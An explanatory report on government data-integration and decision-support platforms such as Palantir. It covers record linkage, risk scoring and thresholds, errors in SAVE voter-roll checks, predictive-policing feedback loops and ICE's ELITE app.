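# Government systems that combine data and rank options: how they shape decisions and become hard to replace

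## What these systems are and which parts of government use them

Public bodies keep their records in many separate computer systems, and a lot of them cannot exchange data. British police officers spend most of their time on administration and work across dozens of systems, each with its own login, according to an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times (2026). The same article cites an official inquiry into maternity care in England, which found that patients routinely get lost between services whose technology does not connect, and that staff write on scraps of paper during emergencies.

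A data-integration platform is software that connects an organisation's separate databases and lets staff search, analyse and act on them in one place. Governments buy such platforms or build their own. Once a platform has joined the records, it can also score people, places or objects and show staff a ranked list of cases to review or actions to take. It then works as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that an official formally makes. The official may be a caseworker, a police officer, a military commander, a hospital manager or a minister.

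### From a record to a decision

In an invented example, a city pays housing benefit at a higher rate to people who live alone, and a small team of caseworkers checks claims for error and fraud. In her claim to the benefits office, Jana Novak states that she lives alone. The city's register of residents lists a second adult at her address. A separate database of parking permits lists a "J. Novák" with the same date of birth but an address on a different street.

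The platform first has to determine whether the Jana Novak and J. Novák in these source records are one person. Deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person or thing is called entity resolution. Here the name and birth date agree, so the software links the two records. It then files the result according to its ontology, the platform's model of the world. The ontology defines the kinds of object (persons, addresses, claims), the links between them (this person lives at that address) and the actions allowed on them (ask for documents, suspend payment).

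A formula then gives each claim a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person or object is to be a threat or a priority. Novak's claim gets points for the second adult and the second address, for a total of 74 out of 100. The software flags cases that score above a threshold, which the city has set at 60. Three hundred claims exceed it, but the team can check only twenty a week, so the software lists the twenty with the highest scores.

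Those twenty claims and the actions the screen offers for each make up the option set, meaning the cases or actions the official sees after filtering and ranking. When the caseworker opens Novak's file, she sees buttons to close the case, ask for documents or suspend payment, and the software recommends suspension. She can follow the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. She might phone Novak and learn that the second adult moved out in spring and nobody updated the register. The platform records whatever she does in the file, and that entry becomes another source record. If she suspends the payment, next year's formula may count the suspension against Novak.

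Before the caseworker made her decision, other people had already made several, mostly without seeing Novak's file. They wrote the matching rule, chose what earns points, set the threshold at 60 and decided that the screen would have three buttons. If the parking permit belongs to a different J. Novák, the caseworker may never find out, because the doubtful match reaches her as part of a score of 74.

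### Showing, ranking and proposing

Software can show officials data, rank cases for them and propose actions, but people tend not to distinguish between these three functions when they debate these systems publicly.

A detective who types in a telephone number and gets every record connected with it is using software to see data. She chooses the question and decides what to read first. According to the Hindustan Times article, police in Bedfordshire used Palantir's software in roughly this way to work through about 100,000 messages in a case against a criminal gang. Software that ranks cases goes further, because it influences which ones get attention at all. One example is a hospital tool that flags patients who have fallen behind on the steps of their cancer treatment. Software can also propose an action. Armed forces use Palantir's product to work out which aircraft is nearest to which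 target and how much ammunition it carries, and it would take little more for the software to suggest which aircraft to assign to which target.

One product can do all of this, depending on how the customer sets it up. This is partly why defenders can describe a platform as a search tool while critics describe the same platform as a machine for picking targets. Evidence or objections about one use may not apply to another. Hours saved on searching messages do not show that a ranking picks the right patients, and an objection to software that proposes air strikes has little force against software used only for search.

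Decision support is also distinct, on paper, from automated decision, in which the software's output takes effect without any person deciding the case. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes systems by how much of the judgement lies with the software. In government "through" algorithms, people keep control and the software carries out bounded tasks, such as applying predefined tax rules to standard inputs. In government "by" algorithms, much of the judgement moves to the software, as in the paper's example of a predictive-policing platform that allocates patrols. Government "with" algorithms is a partnership in which, for instance, urban planners model a policy's effects and use the results in their own deliberations.

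Their scheme does not follow the formal line between decision support and full automation. The tax system may issue assessments that no official ever reads, yet it has almost no discretion. Engin and colleagues place some arrangements in the "by" algorithms category even though people review the output, because the reviewers check recommendations and no longer work out solutions themselves. A human signature therefore does not show whether the person or the system made the decision. The caseworker who accepts all twenty recommendations every week is formally using decision support, but the city would get much the same results from a fully automated system. She might do this because of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. How strong this bias is in real offices is an empirical question that can't be settled by the system's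 formal label.

### From data fusion to Palantir

These systems build on two techniques, data fusion and link analysis, that are older than the companies that now sell them. Military engineers worked on data fusion, which combines readings from radar, sonar and other sensors into one estimate of what an object is and where it is going. US defence laboratories set up a joint working group on the subject in 1986. Police forces used link analysis, which began as hand-drawn charts connecting suspects with telephones, bank accounts and one another. From the 1990s the British company i2 sold Analyst's Notebook, a program that drew such charts on a screen.

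Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, now its chief executive, and three others. The idea was to fight terrorism with the kind of software PayPal used against fraud. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm, invested about $2 million and introduced the engineers to intelligence analysts, whose demands shaped the product over the next two years. Palantir argued that computers alone could not beat an adaptive enemy and that software should help human analysts explore the data. The US Army was reluctant to buy from Palantir, which successfully sued it in 2016 for a second chance at a contract. By late 2025 the Army had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion, according to Zonebourse's *Palantir dépasse les attentes et relève ses objectifs annuels*.

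Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its legally required annual report, describes four platforms. Gotham, which dates from 2008, is for defence and intelligence. It combines data from many sensors and databases in near real time and passes analysts' plans to the people who carry them out. Several police departments have also used it for crime analysis. Foundry does comparable work for companies and civilian agencies. Engineers use it to connect data sources, analysts to clean the data, data scientists to write models, and other staff to run their daily work on the result. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, dates from 2023 and connects other companies' large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to a customer's own data. It also includes tools for building software agents that carry out tasks. Apollo installs and updates the other three platforms on almost any computers the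 customer uses.

The underlying layer is the ontology, a term that ordinarily means a map from data to meaning. Palantir says its version goes further and holds "the data, logic, and actions" that make up a decision. In the housing-benefit case, that would mean storing the scoring formula and the suspend button in the same structure as the data about Novak and her address. This helps explain how a customer can start with a search tool and end up with recommendations without buying a different product. An agency that has built its rules and daily routines into one company's ontology also has more to rebuild elsewhere than an agency that only stored its data there. Economists call everything a customer must spend or risk to change suppliers a switching cost, and they use the term lock-in when such costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

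Some of Palantir's language should be read with caution. In its annual report, the company calls Foundry "a central operating system" for institutions and whole industries. Sir Tom Copinger-Symes, a recently retired British lieutenant general, told The Economist that Palantir is "world-leading" at turning a complicated military mission into flows of data. He also worried that its marketing presents one supplier in a long chain as a complete AI company.

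Palantir has rivals, and some states build their own systems. ChapsVision, a French company, is due to take over Palantir's work for France's internal-security agency, the DGSI, though not before 2028. Artemis, which Thales developed with Atos for the French armed forces ministry, processes large volumes of military data from many sources. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Xinjiang region, combines records on residents and flags individuals for officials to investigate. Chinese cities also run City Brain systems for urban management. Estonia's X-Road instead leaves each agency's database where it is and lets other agencies request data from it, so it can connect a government's records without ranking people.

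### Who uses them, and on what scale

Palantir does not disclose its European clients, so most of what the public knows about them comes from reporters. In 2026 journalists from eighteen countries, led by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, questioned governments, read public documents and filed freedom-of-information requests. VSquare's *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on ‘Dangerous’ Palantir* (2026) reports that they found at least eleven European countries with national-level contracts with the company. The armed forces use its software in eight of these countries, and the national police in five. Grasso's *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (2026) reports that the company's work also extends to healthcare and customs.

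Defence is the most common use in that count. The British defence ministry signed a three-year, £240 million contract with Palantir in December 2025, which *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026) lists among the company's latest British orders. NATO bought Palantir's command and targeting system, Maven, in March 2025, so the armed forces of member states without their own Palantir contract may still use its software. The US Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level in October 2026, according to *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

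The company's police customers include forces in Denmark, Norway and the German state of Hesse. The company started with counterterrorism work, but police in Bedfordshire have also tried its software for reviewing child-protection incidents.

Immigration authorities use these systems both to help people and to deport them. The US Department of Homeland Security is a Palantir customer (Walter and Kurschat, 2026, *Palantir-Aktie dennoch im Minus*), and the company's loudest critics object mainly to its role in tracking and deporting migrants. Poland's government used Palantir's software from 2022 to 2025 to record the movements and whereabouts of Ukrainian refugees, including children. Britain's housing ministry ran a refugee-matching system on it until 2025, then replaced that system with its own.

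The largest European example in health is the National Health Service in England, whose federated data platform connects hospital systems that previously could not exchange data. The energy examples are far less prominent than the health and defence contracts. A British nuclear agency is a customer, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, has used the software commercially.

The sums vary widely between countries. *Avrupa hükümetleri ve AB kurumları Palantir'e en az 1,4 milyar avro ödedi*, a Turkish news report on the investigation, gives this breakdown:

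| Customer | Main users | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence ministry, NHS, a nuclear agency and others | £992 million |
| Lithuania | State data agency, customs | over €67 million, to 2031 |
| Germany | Federal and state police, other public bodies | €47–86 million |
| Norway | Police, customs | €52 million |
| Denmark | Police | €28 million |
| Spain | Defence ministry | €16.5 million |
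| Italy | Defence ministry | €6.2 million |
| EU Aviation Safety Agency | The agency itself | €4.7 million |
| Europol | The agency itself | over €4 million |

At the exchange rate Biselli and Kurz use, the British figure is about €1.18 billion, and the rows add up to roughly the €1.4 billion reported in headlines. Britain therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of what newspapers present as a European total. Palantir is a small budget item for most of the other governments, however important it is to the units that use it.

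The reports also disagree about what the €1.4 billion measures. VSquare's headline and the Turkish report treat it as money that governments have spent. *'A new kind of power'* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) describes it as the value of contracts, which is more likely because Lithuania's contracts run to 2031 and the British government had paid £198.4 million for the NHS platform by March 2026, with more spending planned. As a total of contract values, it is probably too low, because some countries, including the Netherlands and Sweden, refuse to release contract details, citing commercial confidentiality.

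Palantir (2026) reported $953 million in revenue from the US government for the third quarter of 2026, up from $486 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Two quarters at that level would exceed the whole European count, which covers contracts lasting several years. The US government supplied about 41 percent of the company's revenue in the quarter, and American businesses supplied more than the government for the first time, at $984 million. Grasso quotes Karp as telling shareholders in August 2026 that "the growth sucks" in Europe.

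## Joining separate records into one picture

Before a caseworker can see Jana Novak's benefit claim beside a parking permit, engineers have to connect the two databases. Palantir offers several ways to do this. Streaming delivers new data as they arrive, change data capture passes on only the rows that have changed, and a virtual table leaves the data in the source system and reads them when somebody runs a query. The choice affects how old the data on the screen are. If the city copies its register of residents once a month, an adult who moved out of Novak's home on the 2nd can still appear in her household on the 30th.

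Engineers then map the fields by recording what kind of fact each column in each source holds. The work is dull but takes a lot of judgement. The benefits office may write dates with the day first and the parking office with the month first, so 03/04/1985 would mean 3 April in one and 4 March in the other. One database may count lodgers among the adults in a home while another leaves them out. An empty field may mean "no" or that nobody asked. A mistake at this stage affects every row from that source, and officials who see the data later cannot easily spot it.

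### How the ontology limits what officials can look for

The mapped data go into the ontology. *Core concepts*, a page of Palantir's technical documentation, calls the ontology's kinds of object, link and action object types, link types and action types. Each object type also has properties, such as a person's date of birth. The company compares this structure to ordinary tables. An object type resembles a table, an object is like a row, a property is like a column, and a link is like a join between tables.

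Whoever chooses these types also chooses which questions officials can ask later. Suppose the city has a link type "lives at" that connects a person with an address but records no dates. A caseworker can search for everyone linked to Novak's address, but not for people who lived there while Novak was claiming the benefit. If the city has defined only one kind of link between adults in the same home, a search for undeclared partners also returns lodgers, carers and grown-up children. The source database may well hold the missing detail, but the caseworker cannot use it in a search until an engineer maps it.

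Action types restrict her in a similar way, since users change objects by applying actions that somebody has configured. If nobody has configured an action for recording that these are two different people, a caseworker who spots the wrong permit can close the case with the permit still attached to Novak. Engineers can add types and actions later if they find out that officials need them and if the old records contain the necessary data.

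Rival products work similarly. Microsoft describes an ontology of entities, properties and relationships, in which a relationship can have a confidence value and a date from which it holds. A city could use these to show that a permit is only probably Novak's, or that the second adult's registration is three years old, but it has to decide to do so when it sets up the model.

### Deciding whether two records are one person

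Palantir defines an object as corresponding to one real-world entity or event, so somebody must first work out which records belong to the same person. This is easy when every database uses the same reliable identity number. Otherwise the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which can differ between records because people marry, move house and misspell things.

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two Canadian government statisticians, published the standard method for linking records in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and the second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's match weight. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the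 odds that the records match.

Suppose a file of 10 million people includes the person sought, and a record in it has the right surname and date of birth. Surnames agree in 90 percent of true matches and in one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Birth dates agree in 95 percent of true matches and in one in 29,200 pairs of different people, since there are about 29,200 days in 80 years.

| Result of the comparison | Among true matches | Among strangers | Points added |
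|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 |
| Surname disagrees | 0.1 | 0.999 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth agrees | 0.95 | 1/29,200 | +14.8 |
| Date of birth disagrees | 0.05 | 29,199/29,200 | −4.3 |

Before the comparison, the odds that any one record is the right one are 1 to 9,999,999, or −23.3 points. The two agreements bring the total to about 1.3 points. Two to the power of 1.3 is about 2.5, so the odds are about 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71 percent. Nearly three in ten records that match on both surname and birthday therefore belong to a stranger. A rough count gives the same answer. A file of this size would contain about 0.34 strangers who match on both fields by chance, while the right record matches on both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, which is 2.5 times 0.34.

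The 71 percent probability applies to a record judged by itself. The probability rises to about 95 percent if the person is certain to be in the file and the software has searched all of it without finding a second candidate. Police who search a register for a suspect who may live abroad can't be certain that the suspect is in it.

The size of the file matters as much as the quality of the evidence. In a city register of one million people, the same two agreements give odds of 25 to 1, or a 96 percent chance that the match is correct, because there are fewer strangers to confuse with the right person. A matching rule that works well in one city can therefore produce many more false links once the city connects its records to a national register. Comparing more fields helps. If first names also agree, with an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.01, the odds in the larger file rise from 2.5 to 1 to about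 225 to 1.

Adding up points like this assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely, either among true matches or among records of different people. This assumption fails for relatives. Twins usually have the same surname, birthday and birthplace, and often the same address, so each field adds points as if it were separate evidence, even though all the agreements have the same cause. Common names cause a different problem, because u is an average over all surnames. If one person in a hundred has the surname, the correct u is 0.01, and the 71 percent falls to 20 percent. Better software uses a separate u for each name, but an agency has to check that its software does this.

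Fellegi and Sunter also proposed two cut-offs. Software links the pairs above the upper one and rejects those below the lower one, and a clerk reviews the pairs in between. An agency with no clerks to spare can set both cut-offs at the same value, so that nobody reviews the doubtful pairs. A low cut-off attaches strangers' records to people like Novak, while a high one splits one person's records between two identities, so that a hospital may miss an allergy that another clinic recorded.

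### Access rights and the origin of each fact

Once the records are combined, the agency decides who may see and change them. Palantir's software controls this access through roles, which administrators can grant for the whole ontology or for single parts of it. Narrow roles protect Novak's privacy, but they can also stop her caseworker from checking a match. If the caseworker's role covers claims but not parking permits, she can see a score that a permit has raised but can't open the permit itself.

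The last step is to record provenance, meaning where each fact came from. A useful entry includes the source database, the date of the original record and, for a link between two records, the matching rule and match weight. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that nobody can audit, correct or retire knowledge that lacks provenance, and that a merge can make correct provenance wrong. They are writing about stores of facts for AI agents, but the same problems apply to a register of residents.

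### What SAVE got wrong on the voter rolls

US states have recently tried joining records this way for tens of millions of people. The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, which other agencies use to check whether a person is a citizen. The government created it about forty years ago to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In 2025 the department linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, and the Supreme Court revived it in September while the case continues.

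Judge Sooknanan (2026) describes the procedure in *Memorandum Opinion*. A state official uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. The Social Security Administration's system reports separately whether the number, name and birth date match, and returns a citizenship code. "A" means a US citizen, "B" to "F" cover several kinds of noncitizen and a residual "other", and some records have no code. If the code does not confirm citizenship and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews the cases that are still open, according to *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* by Sauer (2026), the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court. Without an immigration number, the automated search stops, and the state has to find one or ask the voter for proof.

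Sauer counts 59.7 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026, and few led to a flag. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas flagged 2,724 of its more than 18 million voters, and ProPublica reported that Louisiana flagged 390 of 2.8 million. North Carolina flagged 1,392 of nearly 8 million in October 2026, or 0.02 percent according to WFAE's *NC sends letters to nearly 1,400 voters flagged as potential noncitizens* (2026).

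Reporters found that at least 87 flagged people in 29 Texas counties were citizens, as were all three flagged voters in Duval County, according to The Texas Tribune. Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026), which summarizes the same investigation, puts the share of citizens at 12 of 84 in Denton County and more than 5 percent across the Texas counties that reported back. The figures for Travis County vary. UA.News' *US Supreme Court allows states to use SAVE database*, which relays an Associated Press count, gives 10 percent of 97 people and possibly up to 21 percent, while The Washington Times (2026) cites court testimony that a quarter had already proved their citizenship. In Polk County, Florida, however, officials confirmed that 69 flagged people were noncitizens and removed them from the roll, the county's elections supervisor told PolitiFact.

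If 5 percent of the people on the whole Texas list were citizens, that would be about 136 people, or one in 130,000 of the 18 million registered voters checked. That is a very low error rate, but a county clerk works only with the names on the list, and in Denton County at least one in seven of those was wrong.

These counts are minimums because they omit citizens who never answer the letter. They also exclude noncitizens whom SAVE passed as citizens. The Washington Times explains that the official accuracy figure of 98 percent for 2025 measures how often staff verified records correctly during manual reviews. Most voters' records never reach manual review, so the figure doesn't account for either group.

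In the errors that Sooknanan describes, SAVE also typically found the right person but an out-of-date fact about her, rather than confusing her with a stranger who shared her birthday. A Social Security number is strong evidence of identity, because even the last four digits agree by chance in only about one in 10,000 pairs. But immigrants can get a number before they become citizens, and they don't have to report the change until they want a new card or claim a benefit. Homeland Security warned in internal assessments in July and September 2025 that such gaps could produce false results. A higher match weight would not have helped, because entity resolution establishes only whose record it is, not whether the record is still true.

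### How a wrong fact spreads and what can be undone

Sauer argues that SAVE only reports that federal records fail to confirm someone's citizenship, never that the person is not a citizen, and that the states decide what to do next. This is hard to reconcile with Sooknanan's account that SAVE can return "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status that no citizen has. Officials also described even unconfirmed results with more certainty as they passed them on. Texas put the names on a list of "potential noncitizens" and told its counties to demand proof and to remove people who did not respond. In Washington, a senior Justice Department official announced that the checks had found "several thousand noncitizens" on the rolls. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that the department declined to say whether anyone had confirmed that finding.

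Anthony Nel, a citizen in Denton County, had 30 days to answer his letter, but his passport had expired. By the time he renewed it two months later, he was no longer registered to vote, Latina Lista recounts, though he eventually got his registration back. Utah instead sent ballots for federal races only to more than 4,000 people who did not answer, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

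Texas already held records that could have prevented some of the letters. The Texas Tribune found that hundreds of flagged voters had registered through the state's Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The state did not compare the list with those files before sending the names to the counties. The comparison would not have settled every case, because some driver's licence records gave the wrong citizenship status, according to the Texas secretary of state, Jane Nelson.

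In a data-integration platform, an error can spread further because the software keeps building on the merged record. If J. Novák is somebody else, Jana Novak's record now includes a second address that isn't hers and links her to the people who live there. The permit raises her risk score, which the city may export to another agency. If the parking office later corrects the permit, the exported score stays wrong.

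How much of this the city can undo depends on how it merged the records. If the software wrote both records into one row and discarded the originals, nobody can tell which address came from whom. A reversible merge keeps the source records intact and stores the judgement that they belong together as a separate entry. If staff withdraw that entry, the platform can separate the two people again. Provenance records show which scores and reports relied on the link, so the city can recalculate the scores and notify whoever received the reports. The design in *An Explicit World Model Based on Data-First Ontology* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives every object a chain of its earlier versions.

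Some SAVE responses name their source, such as "U.S. Citizen (per SSA Record)", but the fields that Sooknanan lists for the Social Security reply do not include the date of the citizenship code. Without that date, an official cannot tell an entry made last year from one made before the voter became a citizen.

Good records help only after somebody notices an error, and they cannot undo a voter's missed election. The mistakes in Texas came to light because counties wrote to the voters, who could object, but people whom police software has wrongly linked to a suspect do not normally get a letter.

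### One central copy or many connected sources

An agency can avoid some of these problems through the way it stores the data. In a central design, the platform copies records from every source into one place. Searches are fast, engineers can run entity resolution over everything at once, and staff can keep working when a source system fails. But the copies go out of date, and an intruder who gets into the store may get all of it. In the 1960s, a proposal for a single US federal data centre, which would probably have identified people by Social Security number, caused a public outcry that helped bring about the Privacy Act of 1974.

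In a federated design, each agency keeps its own records and answers requests for them, as Estonian agencies do through X-Road. Officials get the current entry, so a correction appears the next time someone requests the record, and each agency can log or refuse requests. But every request has to identify the same person in several databases. Estonian agencies can do this because they share a personal identification code for each resident. A government without such a code has to match names and birthdays for each request or keep a central index of who is who, which is itself a sensitive database. Ranking a whole population is also slower when the software must first collect everyone's records from each agency.

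Commercial platforms can combine the two designs. Li and colleagues describe Palantir's ontology as a layer of meaning over several separate data stores, and say its advantage is access to a customer's existing databases. They are promoting a rival database that keeps everything together, so they have no reason to overstate that advantage. Microsoft also supports queries across several sources.

Leaving data in separate databases does not by itself limit what officials can do with them. Sooknanan calls the expanded SAVE a "centralized federal database", but in the procedure she describes, SAVE queries the Social Security Administration's file and receives a set of fields back, much as a federated system would. Until May 2025, users had to look up one person at a time and needed an immigration number, which most US-born citizens do not have. The department then let states submit whole voter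 rolls. By Sauer's account, SAVE went on to process more than a million requests a day for all purposes. At that volume, keeping a voter's record in its original database does little to protect her. The agency that holds the record would have to restrict who may submit queries, for what purpose and about how many people at once.

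## Scoring people and objects as threats or priorities

Jana Novak's benefit claim got 74 points because city staff had listed the things that earn points. Software can also learn weights from past cases, or use a large language model to read documents and pick out what looks important. Each method needs different material and fails in different ways.

### How software arrives at a score

With fixed rules, staff choose fields in the record and attach points or a condition to each. Novak might get 40 points for the second adult and 34 for the second address. The output is a total or a flag, and anyone who has the list of rules can work out where it came from. But somebody guessed the 40 points, and perhaps nobody checked whether claims with a second registered adult are wrong more often than others.

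Engineers train a model on a table of past cases, each with a known outcome, called its label. The city might have 5,000 old claims that caseworkers marked correct or incorrect. Training finds the weights that best reproduce those marks. In logistic regression, a common and fairly simple method, the software adds the weights and converts their sum, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1+e⁻ˢ). Suppose training gives every claim a starting value of −4, adds 1.5 for a second adult and adds 1 for a second address. A claim with neither has a probability of 1.8 percent. Novak's claim has both, so its sum is −1.5 and its probability is 18 percent. This is the chance that caseworkers would have marked her claim incorrect, which may differ from the chance that it is incorrect.

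A language model takes in free text, such as arrest records or letters, and produces text such as an extracted address, a summary or a category like "urgent". US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses one on its tip line. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI uses, analysts get a short summary before they read the tip's details. Staff don't have to define the fields in advance, which makes the method attractive for messy files. But the model can misread a document or leave out the sentence that clears somebody. If staff ask it to rate a person's risk from 1 to 100, the score may not match how often people with that score turn out to be dangerous. The model's output can also become input to one of the other methods, where a misread address looks the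 same as correct data.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the city has 5,000 current claims, of which 250 are wrong. These invented figures show what happens as it raises the threshold:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Wrong claims caught | Wrong claims missed | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 900 | 200 | 50 | 700 |
| 60 | 300 | 120 | 130 | 180 |
| 70 | 40 | 25 | 225 | 15 |

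A higher threshold flags fewer honest claimants but misses more wrong claims. The city can reduce both errors only with better data or a better formula.

The right threshold depends on what happens to the people who score above it. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed case does harm M, acting makes sense when the probability that the claim is wrong exceeds F/(F+M). Wrongly suspending a payment might do four times the harm of missing an error, which puts the threshold for suspension at 80 percent. A needless request for documents might do a ninth of the harm of missing an error, which puts the threshold for a request at 10 percent. Novak's claim scores 18 percent, so the city should ask her for documents but should not suspend her payment. This calculation requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 18 in 100 claims with a score of 18 percent are wrong.

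Staff capacity often sets the threshold. Novak's caseworkers can check twenty claims a week, so the twentieth claim's score is the cutoff. If that score was 73, she made the list by a point. If two caseworkers had been ill that week, nobody would have looked at her file, even though her claim was the same. Output targets can lower the threshold, because a unit that has to make a fixed number of arrests has a reason to keep going down the list until it reaches that number.

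### Why a good detector can produce a bad list

Suppose police score 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. The software detects 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 threats and 9,999 other people. Fewer than 1 percent of the 10,089 people flagged are threats, and the software misses the other ten threats.

The share of threats in the starting population, which statisticians call the base rate, is one in 10,000 here, so even a tiny error rate among harmless people puts far more of them than actual threats on the list. The list still has some value because the chance that any one person on it is a threat is about one in 112, and an analyst who spent ten minutes on each name could get through it in roughly a working year. Customs officers can accept odds like these when they pick containers to scan, since a false alarm delays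 somebody by a few hours. If the next step is a dawn raid on each person listed, 9,999 harmless people will be raided.

The result changes a lot when the software scores a narrower group. The table keeps both error rates the same and assumes that all 100 threats are in the smaller group:

| People scored | Threats flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
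| 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9 | 91% |

This is the best argument for scoring only people whom police already have a reason to suspect. But that reason has to be something the score doesn't already use. If police narrow the group to people who phoned a known bomb-maker, and the score also depends mainly on phone contacts, the innocent people in the group will all get high scores, and the software will wrongly flag far more than 1 percent of them. The group will also leave out any threat who never phoned the bomb-maker.

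### Arrests in place of crimes

These calculations require knowing who the real threats were. Agencies rarely know this, so they train and test models on a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for the one they care about. For example, they use arrests as a proxy for crime and past investigations for fraud.

An arrest requires an offence or a suspicion, an officer nearby and a decision to arrest. If drug possession is equally common in two districts but police search people three times as often in one, that district will have about three times as many arrests. A model trained on those arrests may predict future arrests very well but predict poorly who carries drugs. Fraud data have a similar problem, because claims that nobody investigated are often labelled honest in the training data, and a claim that ended in a repayment may have contained only a mistake on a form.

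Testing the model on more of the same records won't expose the problem, because their labels have the same bias. An agency can get better labels by investigating a random sample of cases, including ones with low scores. That takes staff time and produces few hits, so managers are tempted to skip it. Removing a sensitive field such as nationality doesn't solve the problem either, because a postcode or language preference can reveal much of the same information.

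### How patrols produce the records that direct patrols

The records get worse when the score also decides where officials look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes this with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

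In a hypothetical city, crime is equally common in two districts, North and South, but police have recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded incidents, and half of the patrols in each district discover an incident. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to North and discover 30 incidents, while about 40 go to South and discover 20, bringing the totals to about 90 and 60. North still has 60 percent of the recorded incidents, so the new data seem to confirm the old data, and on average its share does not move toward the true 50 percent.

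When crime rates differ, the loop sends a growing share of patrols to the district with more crime. Suppose both districts start with 50 records, and a patrol discovers an incident 60 percent of the time in North and 50 percent of the time in South. A fair split would send about 55 percent of patrols to North. But on the average path, by the time South has 5,000 records, North has about 12,600 and gets 72 percent of the patrols. With 100 patrols a day, this takes about ten months. North's share then keeps rising towards 100 percent.

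Ensign and colleagues propose that police give a discovery less weight the more likely they were to be there to make it. With two districts, they would keep each discovery in North with a probability equal to South's share of the records, and each discovery in South with a probability equal to North's share. In the first example, they keep 40 percent of North's 30 discoveries and 60 percent of South's 20, leaving 12 in each district. North's share of the records falls from 60 to 58 percent and keeps falling towards 50. In the second example, it settles at about 55 percent. The correction works because North's gain in records is now proportional to its patrol share times South's share times North's crime rate. South's gain includes the same two shares, so the gains differ only if the crime rates do.

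The method changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it with a product whose inner workings it can't see. Incidents reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, but Ensign and colleagues show that they don't remove it. The correction also assumes that officers record incidents the same way everywhere. If patrols in North write up behaviour that patrols in South ignore, the corrected model will treat the difference in recording as a difference in crime.

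A study of real records supports the same conclusion. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts Kristian Lum and William Isaac's finding that PredPol, a commercial policing model, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. They ran the published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California, so their result simulates what patrols would have done there.

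### ELITE scores addresses, and officers look for crowded areas

ICE officers use a Palantir app called ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. Cox (2026), in *USA*, describes it from a user guide that the news site 404 Media obtained. An officer selects a person on a map and sees their name, photograph, date of birth and address, with a "confidence score" out of 100 for the address. The guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25. The score depends on which source supplied the address and how recent it is.

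*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on how accurate the system is, even though its scores have two decimal places, which suggests a measured probability. Even a perfect score would show an officer only that the person lives at the address, not whether he is dangerous or whether the law allows ICE to deport him.

DHS and Palantir both describe ELITE as a modest tool. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a language model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers check the results before they act. The department concluded that the output is not a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. That conclusion exempted ELITE from the extra safeguards that federal policy applies by default to AI in law enforcement. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth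 within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 45 other active uses in the department that were exempted the same way. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. The company denied that ELITE is meant to prioritise places where many people might be detained.

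An ICE officer known as J.B. described a different use of the app under oath. He said he would skip a house with a single pin and a 10 percent chance that the person lived there, and go to a denser area instead, according to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. The pins marked people with an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony that the term could cover any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even by people who later became citizens.

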